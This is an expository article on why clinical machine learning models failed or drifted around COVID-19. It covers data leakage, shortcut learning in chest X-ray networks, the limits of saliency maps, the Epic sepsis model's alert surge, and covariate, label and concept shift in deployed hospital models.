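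If 40% of the test images were also in the training set, and the network has memorised those but gets only 60% of new images right, the paper will report an accuracy of 76% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6), but a hospital will get 60%. Accuracy can be inflated in the same way without duplicate files. A CT scan is a stack of slices, and if a team divides the slices at random, neighbouring slices of the same lung end up in both the training and test sets. Dividing the data by patient prevents this.

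*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (Harkness, Hall and colleagues, 2021) measured how much one merged dataset had inflated results. COVIDx, then the most widely used public collection, combined five sources and sorted X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. The team traced 4,305 of the "pneumonia" images back to their original labels and found that only 264 (6%) had been labelled as pneumonia. The others showed fluid, masses and other abnormalities. The "normal" images left out patients with any other lung problem, though emergency departments see many such patients.

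The team then trained three published networks on COVIDx and tested them on 1,369 X-rays from the teaching hospitals in Leeds:

| Network | Accuracy on COVIDx | Accuracy in Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 45% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 22% |
| COVID-Net | 86% | 44% |

Of the Leeds images, 611 (45%) came from patients with COVID-19, so labelling every image "COVID-19" would have been as accurate as using the best network. Some drop in accuracy was to be expected because the Leeds labels were stricter, but Harkness and colleagues consider the drop too large for a change of hospital alone to explain.

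*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* also reports disappointing results on data from several hospitals. Many of the models it covers had published AUROCs above 0.90 but scored lower in this benchmark.

### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a network relies on something that accompanies the disease in the training images but is not a sign of it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the example of collapsed lungs. Doctors treat them with a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray, and a network can learn to detect the drain. It then does well on patients already diagnosed and treated, but worse on those without a drain, who still need a diagnosis.

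Many teams trained COVID-19 networks on datasets that took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative X-rays from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) call this near worst-case confounding, because any difference between the collections, however trivial, predicts the diagnosis perfectly. They built such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. They trained networks of the usual design on it and tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The networks did very well on unused images from the original dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones.

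The team considered other explanations. Simpler networks might have been less prone to the problem, but their performance fell as much. Some infected people have clear lungs, which might have made the Spanish positives harder to detect, but the gap remained when the team counted only those in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

To find out what the networks were using, the team made saliency maps, which are heat maps that colour each part of an image by its influence on the prediction. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, and the small "L" or "R" that a radiographer places beside the patient to mark left and right. The style of these letters differed between the collections.

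The team then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The letter from the positive image raised the network's odds of COVID-19 in the negative image about a million-fold, and the reverse swap cut the odds in the positive image by a factor of about 280. When the team moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, the odds rose about 700-fold. In each experiment, no more than four of the 1,000 random changes had a larger effect. These experiments show that the networks used markers and positioning, but they covered only individual images, so they don't measure how much of the overall performance came from those features.

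In another experiment, which Roberts and colleagues cite, Maguolo and Nanni removed the lungs from the X-rays. Their network could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUROC of at least 0.92, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

External validation would catch many, but not all, of these shortcuts. Radiographers usually X-ray a very sick patient from the front, in bed, and a healthier one from behind, standing up. A network can recognise the direction in images from any hospital, so this shortcut will work wherever sicker patients are more likely to have COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could recognise both the direction of the X-ray and the patient's sex in images from new hospitals. They conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. The test in Spain measured the half of the performance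 that was lost, but how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts is a guess.

Collecting images from the same region didn't solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish images, and those networks did badly on the original dataset. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital in an earlier period, while the positives came from several hospitals during the pandemic.

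What seems to work is taking cases and controls from the same hospitals at the same time. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, trained one network on a later version of COVIDx and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group, where both kinds of patient came from the same hospitals between March and October 2020. The two training sets were about the same size. These are the AUROCs:

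| Training data | Same source | Wisconsin | Spain | American multi-hospital collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer comparing only the first column would have chosen the wrong network. The Henry Ford figures also suggest that 0.78 may be about the best a network can do at detecting COVID-19 from the chest X-rays of ordinary patients. If so, the many papers reporting 0.95 or more should have aroused suspicion.

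More varied training data does not help a model work on new datasets if the data varies in the wrong ways. *Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images* (2021) describes networks with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.99 on their own datasets and close to 0.5 on others. A network trained on both an American and an Iranian dataset scored above 0.92 on each of them but 0.475 on a Chinese one, slightly worse than guessing.

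### Why a heat map does not settle the matter

Roberts and colleagues recommend that developers use heat maps to show that a model relies on the right parts of an image. If the map highlights a letter in the corner, the model may be relying on something irrelevant to the disease. But a map that highlights the lungs is only weak evidence that the model is sound, because it shows which area influenced the output, not what the model detected there.

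Zhang and colleagues showed the problem with shortcuts that cover the whole image. They randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays into two groups and changed the contrast or sharpness of one group. A network trained to tell the groups apart could learn only contrast or sharpness, since nobody in either group was ill. These networks separated COVID-19 patients from the others in COVIDx with AUROCs of 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness. On the three hospital collections, they did little better or worse than guessing. A network that relied on sharpness could produce a heat map centred on the lungs, and a radiologist would see nothing wrong with it.

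Developers also offer heat maps as a safeguard for individual patients, on the theory that a doctor will notice when the network has relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two networks trained at one American hospital and then used on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. Across 520 findings at Stanford, at most 57.5% of the maps had their hottest point inside the area that radiologists had outlined. Other radiologists who marked the same findings hit that area 88.8% of the time.

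The team then tried to predict which of the networks' positive findings were wrong. The networks' confidence predicted these errors modestly well, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.69. Adding a measure of how concentrated the heat map was on the chest made almost no difference, and the statistical analysis ruled out an AUROC improvement of more than about 0.01. In Hanoi, adding the measure made error detection worse for one network. Maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer in Hanoi.

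These results don't contradict DeGrave and colleagues, who looked at many maps to get ideas about what their networks had learned and then tested those ideas by editing images. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), their computer science department at the University of Washington, that a network may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems appear only across many. A doctor with one patient has only one map and so may not see these problems.

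Chapagai and colleagues also found that a threshold set at one hospital can fail at another, regardless of which parts of the image the network uses. One network detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the original hospital but 0.8% at Stanford, although its AUROC for the condition at Stanford was still above 0.82. It ranked the patients well, but nearly all of them scored below the threshold that the team had set at the original hospital.

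### Random splits hide change over time

Developers usually test a model by setting aside a random share of their patients. This checks for overfitting, but it also lets a model tested on patients from December train on other patients from December. In a hospital, the model can only learn from past patients.

Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, measured the difference at a hospital in Linz, Austria. They wanted to diagnose COVID-19 from blood tests that the hospital was doing anyway. They had 70,870 cases from 2019, all assumed to be free of the virus, and 9,014 from 2020 with a PCR result. They trained six kinds of model on up to 100 blood measurements plus age, sex and type of admission, and tested them in three ways:

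| Test patients | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random share of all patients, mostly from 2019 | 0.965 |
| Random share of the patients with a PCR result in 2020 | 0.917 |
| All patients from November and December 2020, after training on earlier ones | 0.814 |

The fall from 0.965 to 0.917 came from using more realistic controls. Patients from 2019 had come to hospital for all kinds of reasons, while doctors in 2020 often ordered a PCR test because a patient already looked infected. It is harder to tell infected patients from others with similar symptoms, but this is what hospitals need a model to do.

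Roland and colleagues attribute the further fall to 0.814 to change over time. The share of tested patients who had the virus rose from about 4% before November to about 30% in the last two months, and the average blood results of infected patients also changed. But part of the fall may have come from training on fewer infected patients. About three quarters of infected patients arrived in those last two months, so the model in the time-ordered test had trained on roughly 230 of them, compared with about 620 in the random test.

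Another of their experiments avoids this problem by testing a single trained model in two consecutive months. In most months the AUROC was lower than the team expected from the previous month's result, but the only statistically clear difference was in December, when the model did better than expected. Performance therefore varied from month to month, but this experiment does not show a steady decline, or how much of the 0.10 drop comes from change over time.

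Performance fell less for predictions of death among infected patients. The best AUROC was 0.881 with a random split and 0.857 with a time-ordered split, a difference about as large as the variation between random splits. This makes sense if the pandemic changed who came in for testing more than it changed which infected patients died. Even a time-ordered test covers only changes that occur before development ends, and models can keep losing accuracy after deployment.

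### Does the emergency excuse the errors?

Doctors in March 2020 had few tests and no proven treatment. A rough model then might have been more useful than a good one a year later, if it improved on what doctors already had. The London comparison suggests that models for predicting who would get worse did not, since none consistently beat age or oxygen level alone. The case for using a rough model for diagnosis is strongest where laboratory tests were scarce, but a model with an unknown error rate is a poor substitute for a test.

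Urgency explains some of the errors. Early teams had data on few patients because few had been treated and recorded. PCR tests were rationed, so some labels were bound to be wrong. Most computer scientists had no access to hospital images and could use only public collections. DeCaprio's team used pneumonia admissions because it had no data on COVID-19 admissions. It was open about the substitution, and the choice seems reasonable for the time.

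Other errors would have taken little time to avoid. A team that has predictions and outcomes can check calibration without collecting more data. Looking up what a public dataset contains and how old its patients are takes an afternoon, as does dividing images by patient. Leaving out patients who are still in hospital is partly a result of haste, but statisticians have long had methods for incomplete follow-up, and a team can also include only patients admitted early enough for their outcomes to be known.

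Shortcut learning was also known before the pandemic. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, published in 2018, describes a network trained on X-rays from two American hospital systems, one of which had far more pneumonia than the other. Its AUROC was 0.931 on those systems and 0.815 on a third. Ranking patients only by which of the two systems they came from gave an AUROC of 0.861. This result was good reason not to take all the positive cases from one source and all the negative cases from another.

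Good work could also be done quickly. Knight and colleagues built the 4C score and tested it on new patients within the pandemic's first year. Unlike most teams, they had a national research network that was already collecting records. The other teams would have benefited from the advice DeGrave and Janizek give in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. They want every participating hospital to supply data from patients both with and without the disease, and clinicians to help identify likely shortcuts before training starts.

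The X-ray networks probably did little direct harm, because hardly anyone used them. DeGrave considers clinical use "rare or nonexistent", since hospitals diagnosed COVID-19 with PCR tests and were wary of being sued. COVID-Net, which did no better in Leeds than calling every patient infected, may be an exception. Several hospitals installed it, but it is unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

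## What happened to models already in use when the pandemic arrived?

Most of the older models that researchers have checked ranked patients almost as well during the pandemic as before it, but several gave more false alarms and some gave less accurate probabilities. The best-known failure is a sepsis model that the University of Michigan switched off in April 2020, but it had performed badly there before COVID-19 arrived.

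Models already in use when the pandemic arrived are a better test of change over time than those built for COVID-19. Unlike in the New Zealand test of the 4C score, the hospital stayed the same while the patients and their care changed. The pandemic was therefore a natural experiment, a comparison that arose without a researcher planning it.

Three of the models below ran in live systems during the pandemic. Researchers tested the others afterwards on stored records.

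### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ failure caused by an infection, and patients are more likely to die if treatment is late. In 2018, Epic released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version is a regression model with fixed weights. The software scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a set threshold.

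In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged patients in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight of them to find one case. Doctors were already treating many of those cases. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late.

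Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis model alerts because nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and at hospitals in New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

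| Week | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert generally rose in the larger hospitals and varied more in the smaller ones.

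### Why more alerts need not mean worse predictions

The share of patients with an alert would have risen even if the model had worked as before, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the healthier patients were missing. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have covered 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The missing patients therefore explain at most the rise from 9% to 14%. They can't explain why the number of alerts also rose, and most of that increase came after the wards had emptied.

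The extra alerts could still have been correct. Suppose the model still catches 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 17% of other patients, as it did in the Michigan validation, while the share of patients with sepsis rises from 7% to 20%. The share of patients flagged then rises from 18% to 20%, and the share of flagged patients who have sepsis rises from an eighth to about a third. A rise in sepsis alone would not have doubled the share of patients with alerts, so COVID-19 patients without sepsis probably had high scores too. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so nobody can tell from their figures how many alerts were false.

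Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) are more definite in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off. Their explanation is plausible, since a fever in April 2020 was often a sign of the new virus, but they give no accuracy figures either.

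Some indirect evidence suggests that sicker patients made the model less accurate. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an analysis of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. But the analysis compared different hospitals, and the model may not do worse at a single hospital when its patients become sicker.

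Pausing the alerts was reasonable whether or not accuracy had fallen. Even correct alerts interrupt staff, and Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals designed their responses to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, so those responses may not suit COVID-19. Michigan also lost little by pausing them, because the model had been missing two thirds of sepsis cases before the pandemic.

Epic has since released a second version, which it fits to each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, and the original had 0.65 to 0.84. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

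### Two live models that changed little

The University of Michigan also had a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that patients often catch in hospital. From July 2020 to June 2021, it calculated a daily risk for every eligible patient without showing it to staff. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.767 across 26,864 hospital stays, compared with 0.778 on stored records from the year before. That difference is well within the margin of error, but the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, known as the Brier score, rose from 0.163 to 0.189.

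Most of the performance gap came from the data feed rather than the pandemic. The model had been trained on a research database that the hospital fills with a delay and cleans up, while the live version used a faster, rougher feed. For example, nurses may enter a temperature hours after taking it and backdate it. The team later extracted the same period's data from the research database, which let them separate the effect of the feed from the effect of the date. The earlier year probably included the first months of COVID-19, so the comparison is not purely between normal times and the pandemic.

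The other model covers far more people. The Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score estimates the chance that an American veteran will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. The Veterans Health Administration calculates it every week for more than 5 million people and uses the highest-scoring tenth as its high-risk group for several purposes. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked what happened by the following March. Their counts give these figures:

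| Date of score | Veterans admitted or dead within 90 days | Share of the high-risk group admitted or dead | Share of all admissions and deaths that were in the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 3.8% | 18% | 48% |
| December 2018 | 3.9% | 18% | 47% |
| December 2019 | 3.1% | 16% | 50% |
| December 2020 | 3.0% | 14% | 48% |

Kolla and colleagues describe the fall from 18% to 14% as performance drift and estimate that it meant 18,288 more false alarms. But the score flagged 48% of the admissions and deaths in both 2016 and 2020. The percentage fell because fewer veterans were admitted or died. Since the high-risk group is always a tenth of the total, more of its members were bound to avoid both outcomes.

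The timing is also evidence against the pandemic as the main cause. The largest drop was between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, and the 90 days after December 2019 ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached the United States.

### Emergency admissions in Southampton and Perth

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, built a model that predicts whether a patient arriving at the emergency department will be admitted. It uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They trained it on 40,309 visits to Southampton General Hospital in England from April 2019 onwards, then tested it on 37,367 later visits before the first national lockdown and 4,726 visits between the lockdown on 23 March 2020 and the end of April.

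The AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826, a small drop but too large to be chance. Precision, the share of predicted admissions that were real, rose over the same period. Fewer people were coming in with minor injuries, so a larger share of patients needed a bed, and a prediction of "admit" was more likely to be right even if the model was no better. With the threshold set to catch 75% of admissions, the model gave more false alarms among the patients who went home, but a hospital that tracked only precision would have concluded that the model had improved.

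Some of the trouble came from the records, because the hospital's software at first had no category for COVID-19. Staff instead entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put the useful details, such as low oxygen, in another field. Duckworth and colleagues found that the reason for the visit contributed less to the predictions during the pandemic, while breathing rate and the way the patient arrived contributed more. The patients were already changing in the first weeks of March, before the AUROC had measurably fallen.

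*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) covers the same task over a much longer period in Perth, Australia. Williams, Sinha and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly higher than in training, and was at least 0.844 in every quarter.

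The probabilities were less stable. Adding up the patients' risks gives a forecast of how many beds the hospital will need. This forecast was wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day, in a hospital with roughly 60 emergency admissions a day. The error was largest in the first quarter of 2022, when Western Australia had its first large wave of COVID-19. Regular retraining cut the average error to between four and five beds.

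### Deaths after surgery in Munich

The clearest evidence of harm from the first wave comes from two studies at a university hospital in Munich. Both use models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital after an operation, based on information available before it. In April and May 2020 the hospital postponed planned operations, and the patients it still operated on were older and sicker.

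Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, trained an XGBoost model and a neural network on operations from June 2014 to March 2020, then trained new versions with data from the first wave added. Besides the AUROC, they report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over all thresholds. Since only about 1% of patients die, guessing gives an AUPR of about 0.01. The table gives each AUROC with the AUPR in brackets.

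| Test patients | XGBoost, older data only | XGBoost, first wave added | Neural network, older data only | Neural network, first wave added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside from the training period | 0.951 (0.144) | 0.923 (0.142) | 0.942 (0.187) | 0.877 (0.080) |
| April–May 2020 (first wave) | 0.914 (0.074) | – | 0.914 (0.074) | – |
| June–September 2020 | 0.931 (0.150) | 0.907 (0.052) | 0.907 (0.160) | 0.747 (0.041) |
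| October 2020–May 2021 | 0.944 (0.177) | 0.942 (0.174) | 0.958 (0.193) | 0.912 (0.106) |
| June–October 2021 | 0.944 (0.118) | 0.937 (0.136) | 0.899 (0.145) | 0.884 (0.073) |

The AUPR of both older models fell by half or more in the first wave. At its usual threshold, the XGBoost model still flagged 17 of the 22 patients who died, a slightly higher share than usual. But it also wrongly flagged 10.6% of the survivors, up from 7.3%. Its AUPR returned to normal by the summer without retraining, as planned surgery resumed.

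Adding data from the first wave did not help. Andonov and colleagues conclude that retraining too early can make a model worse, but their evidence is weak. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, too few to explain why the neural network did so much worse even on held-out patients from its own training period. More likely, its training was unstable. The low scores for June to September also seem to be based on very few deaths. The retrained XGBoost model's published sensitivity for that period, 46% (confidence interval 19% to 75%), corresponds to 6 of 13 deaths, although 61 patients died in those months.

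In the second study, *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) asked whether a different algorithm would have degraded less. They used software that builds models automatically to train 269 models on data from 102,666 operations between June 2014 and December 2019. The models were of six types, ranging from simple regression to neural networks and combinations of several models. Between January–March 2020 and April–May 2020, the average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and the average AUPR from 0.22 to 0.07. AUROC fell by 4% to 6% for every model type.

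The team also tried giving older operations less weight in training, using only data from the last six months of 2019, and putting all the numerical measurements on a common scale. None of these changes prevented the loss, which makes sense because all three still relied on data from before the pandemic, which could not show what April 2020 would be like.

The fall in AUPR from 0.22 to 0.07 probably overstates how much the models worsened. On the much larger group of patients set aside from 2014 to 2019, the average AUPR was 0.12, so the models did unusually well in early 2020, when 49 patients died. The two studies also used the same first-wave patients, so all 269 models and the earlier ones were tested on the same 22 deaths. False alarms increased, but how much precision fell is uncertain.

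### Six models at two other German hospitals

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found much more stability. They built separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at a general hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. The training data ended in 2017 at Nürtingen and in 2018 at Bad Oeynhausen.

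| Model | AUROC 2019 | AUROC 2020 | AUROC 2021 | Patients flagged, 2019 | Patients flagged, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, Nürtingen | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 22.6% | 26.6% |
| Delirium, Nürtingen | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 11.6% | 15.4% |
| Sepsis, Nürtingen | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 13.1% | 17.2% |
| Kidney injury, Bad Oeynhausen | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 32.7% | 32.8% |
| Delirium, Bad Oeynhausen | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 20.6% | 20.5% |
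| Sepsis, Bad Oeynhausen | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 12.8% | 12.8% |

None of the differences in AUROC between years was statistically significant. Net benefit, which weighs useful alerts against needless ones, also showed no significant change at the thresholds that matter to doctors. Calibration shifted somewhat for sepsis at both hospitals and for delirium at Nürtingen, but not for kidney injury.

Alerts at Nürtingen increased during the pandemic, as the Epic model's did, but the increase had begun earlier. The sepsis model flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and a larger share every year after. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think this was probably because the hospital was recording more observations per patient. Someone who compared only 2019 with 2021 could easily have blamed COVID-19 for the increase.

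This was an easier test than the one in Munich. The team reports one figure per year, so two bad months in spring 2020 would hardly show. It also scored patients at the end of their stay, when the record is complete and may already contain signs of the illness. Most of the team work for Dedalus, which sells hospital software. Still, the study covers six models and more than 370,000 hospital cases, and is good evidence that the pandemic did not cause a lasting decline in performance at these two hospitals.

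### What separated the robust models from the fragile ones

An abrupt change in who came to hospital seems to have been the main cause of drops in performance. The clearest drops, in Munich and Southampton, occurred in the weeks when planned operations stopped or people with minor injuries stayed at home. Munich's XGBoost model recovered when its usual patients returned, so the patterns it had learned from them still held.

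How a hospital defines the outcome may matter too. Of the three conditions Cabanillas Silva and colleagues studied, only kidney injury, which they defined by laboratory values, had stable calibration at both hospitals. They identified delirium and sepsis from the diagnosis codes that staff enter at discharge, and coding habits change. Emergency admission is also an unsteady outcome because it depends partly on free beds. The team offers this explanation as a hypothesis, and only a few models support it.

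The type of algorithm made less difference. All six types lost accuracy in Munich, while a simple regression model for veterans and complex neural networks in Nürtingen and Bad Oeynhausen stayed accurate.

How a hospital turns scores into alerts also affects what staff notice. The Epic model used a fixed threshold, so the number of alerts rose when scores rose across the wards. The veterans' high-risk group is always a tenth of the total, so a change in scores cannot cause a surge of alerts. But if risk rises for everyone, the group leaves out more of the people who need help.

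## Why do deployed models get worse over time?

Once a hospital installs a model, its weights usually stay fixed while patients, treatments and record systems change. The accuracy of the model's predicted probabilities tends to decline more than its ability to rank patients by risk. A model can also appear to get worse because doctors act on its warnings. If they prevent a death, the warning later looks like a false alarm.

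### Three kinds of shift

Let X be the data a model has about a patient and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease or event and 0 otherwise. P(X) is the mix of patients, P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome for a patient with particular data. A prediction model estimates P(Y|X).

*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a guide for radiologists, divides the changes that make models decay into three types. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same, so the hospital has different patients but a given patient has the same risk as before. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, so the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so a patient with the same data has a different risk than before.

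| Type | COVID-19 case | Ordinary case | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Hospitals postponed planned operations, which left older and sicker patients | The local population ages | AUROC can rise or fall |
| Label shift | The share of tested patients with the virus in Linz rose from about 4% to about 30% | Influenza is common in winter and rare in summer | AUROC stays the same, but probabilities are too high or too low |
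| Concept shift | Dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on oxygen | A hospital changes its criteria for a diagnosis | AUROC and calibration can both worsen |

A model that has learned P(Y|X) correctly stays calibrated under covariate shift. Its AUROC can still change, because patients are easier to rank when some are young and healthy and others are old and very ill than when all of them are old and ill. Real models only approximate P(Y|X), and they are usually least accurate for patients who were rare in the training data. If such patients become common, calibration gets worse.

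The effect of label shift follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a patient has the disease:

odds of disease given X = [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

Label shift changes how common a disease is but not how it presents, so it multiplies every patient's odds of having the disease by the same factor. The model still ranks patients in the same order and its AUROC does not change, but all its probabilities are wrong. Suppose the share of patients with a disease falls from 20% to 2%. The overall odds of disease fall from 0.25 to about 0.02, so each patient's odds are about 12 times lower. If the model still predicts a 50% risk for a patient, the real risk is now about 7.5%.

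Concept shift has no such simple rule. Dexamethasone helped patients on oxygen, so it changed both the overall death rate and how strongly the need for oxygen predicted death. A sudden change is also hard to learn from data. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), Challen, Denny and colleagues give the example of a drug that regulators withdraw for safety reasons. Programmers can change a system of written rules the same day, but they have no records of patients treated without the drug with which to retrain a machine learning model.

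Real cases rarely fit one type exactly. In Linz, the number of infected patients changed, but so did their average blood results, so the shift was not purely label shift. Concept shift often comes from a change in something the model has no data on. If the 4C score had included steroid treatment as an input, the growing use of dexamethasone would have been partly covariate shift, and the score could have accounted for it.

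### The same test with fewer ill patients

Label shift matters to doctors because it changes how likely a patient with a positive result is to have the disease. Suppose a diagnostic model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a hospital uses it on 1,000 patients at the height of an epidemic and on another 1,000 after the epidemic has died down.

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
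|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 160/240 = 67% | 16/114 = 14% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. At the height of the epidemic, a doctor who treats every flagged patient is right two times out of three. A few months later, with the same model, the doctor is right only one time in seven. Negative results become more reassuring over the same period, as the share of unflagged patients who have the disease falls from 5% to less than 0.5%.

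A hospital that checks only sensitivity and specificity would see no change, because the model still tells ill patients from healthy ones as well as it did before. In a real epidemic, both figures would probably change too, because severe cases are easier to detect than mild ones and the mix of the two changes as testing expands.

### When the records change

A model's inputs come only from what staff and machines enter in the record, so they can change even when the patients have not. Challen and colleagues describe an eye-disease program that worked on scans from one make of scanner but not another, until its developers added a step to convert the images. American hospitals replaced their entire set of diagnosis codes in October 2015. Southampton's missing category for COVID-19 caused a similar problem.

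Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how much a new record system can worsen a model's performance. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital that researchers widely use to develop models. The public version hides the real dates to protect patients. The team got permission to see the year of each stay, so it could train models on earlier patients and test them on later ones.

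In 2008 the hospital switched its intensive care software from CareVue to MetaVision. The new software gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model trained on the old codes no longer received any data for item 211, and it had learned nothing about item 220045.

The team used 181 laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours of 21,877 stays, plus basic facts such as sex, to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. They retrained each model every year on all earlier records and tested it on the following year. They did this once with the raw codes and once with the 181 codes sorted into 68 groups using clinicians' knowledge, with every kind of heart rate entry, for example, in a single group. The table shows the average AUROC from 2003 onwards and the largest drop below the first test year. The last two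 models in the table are neural networks that process the measurements hour by hour.

| Model | Average AUROC, raw codes | Average AUROC, grouped | Largest drop, raw codes | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With raw codes, the random forest's AUROC fell by as much as 0.29. Most models did not recover quickly even though the team retrained them every year, because nearly all the records they trained on still used the old codes. GRU-D, which is designed to handle missing values, began to recover after about two years of new data.

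Grouping the codes removed most of the loss, which suggests that the labels on the data were the main problem and that the medicine had changed much less. Performance on the grouped data was also steady from the start, although the training set grew tenfold between the first test year and the last. Automatic methods worked less well. Sorting the codes by their written descriptions helped some models, but compressing the 181 measurements mathematically gave worse results than using them unchanged.

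A developer with only the public data could not have seen any of this. When the team mixed all the years at random, the random forest on raw codes had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.76 when tested year by year. With grouped codes, it scored 0.86 and 0.85, respectively.

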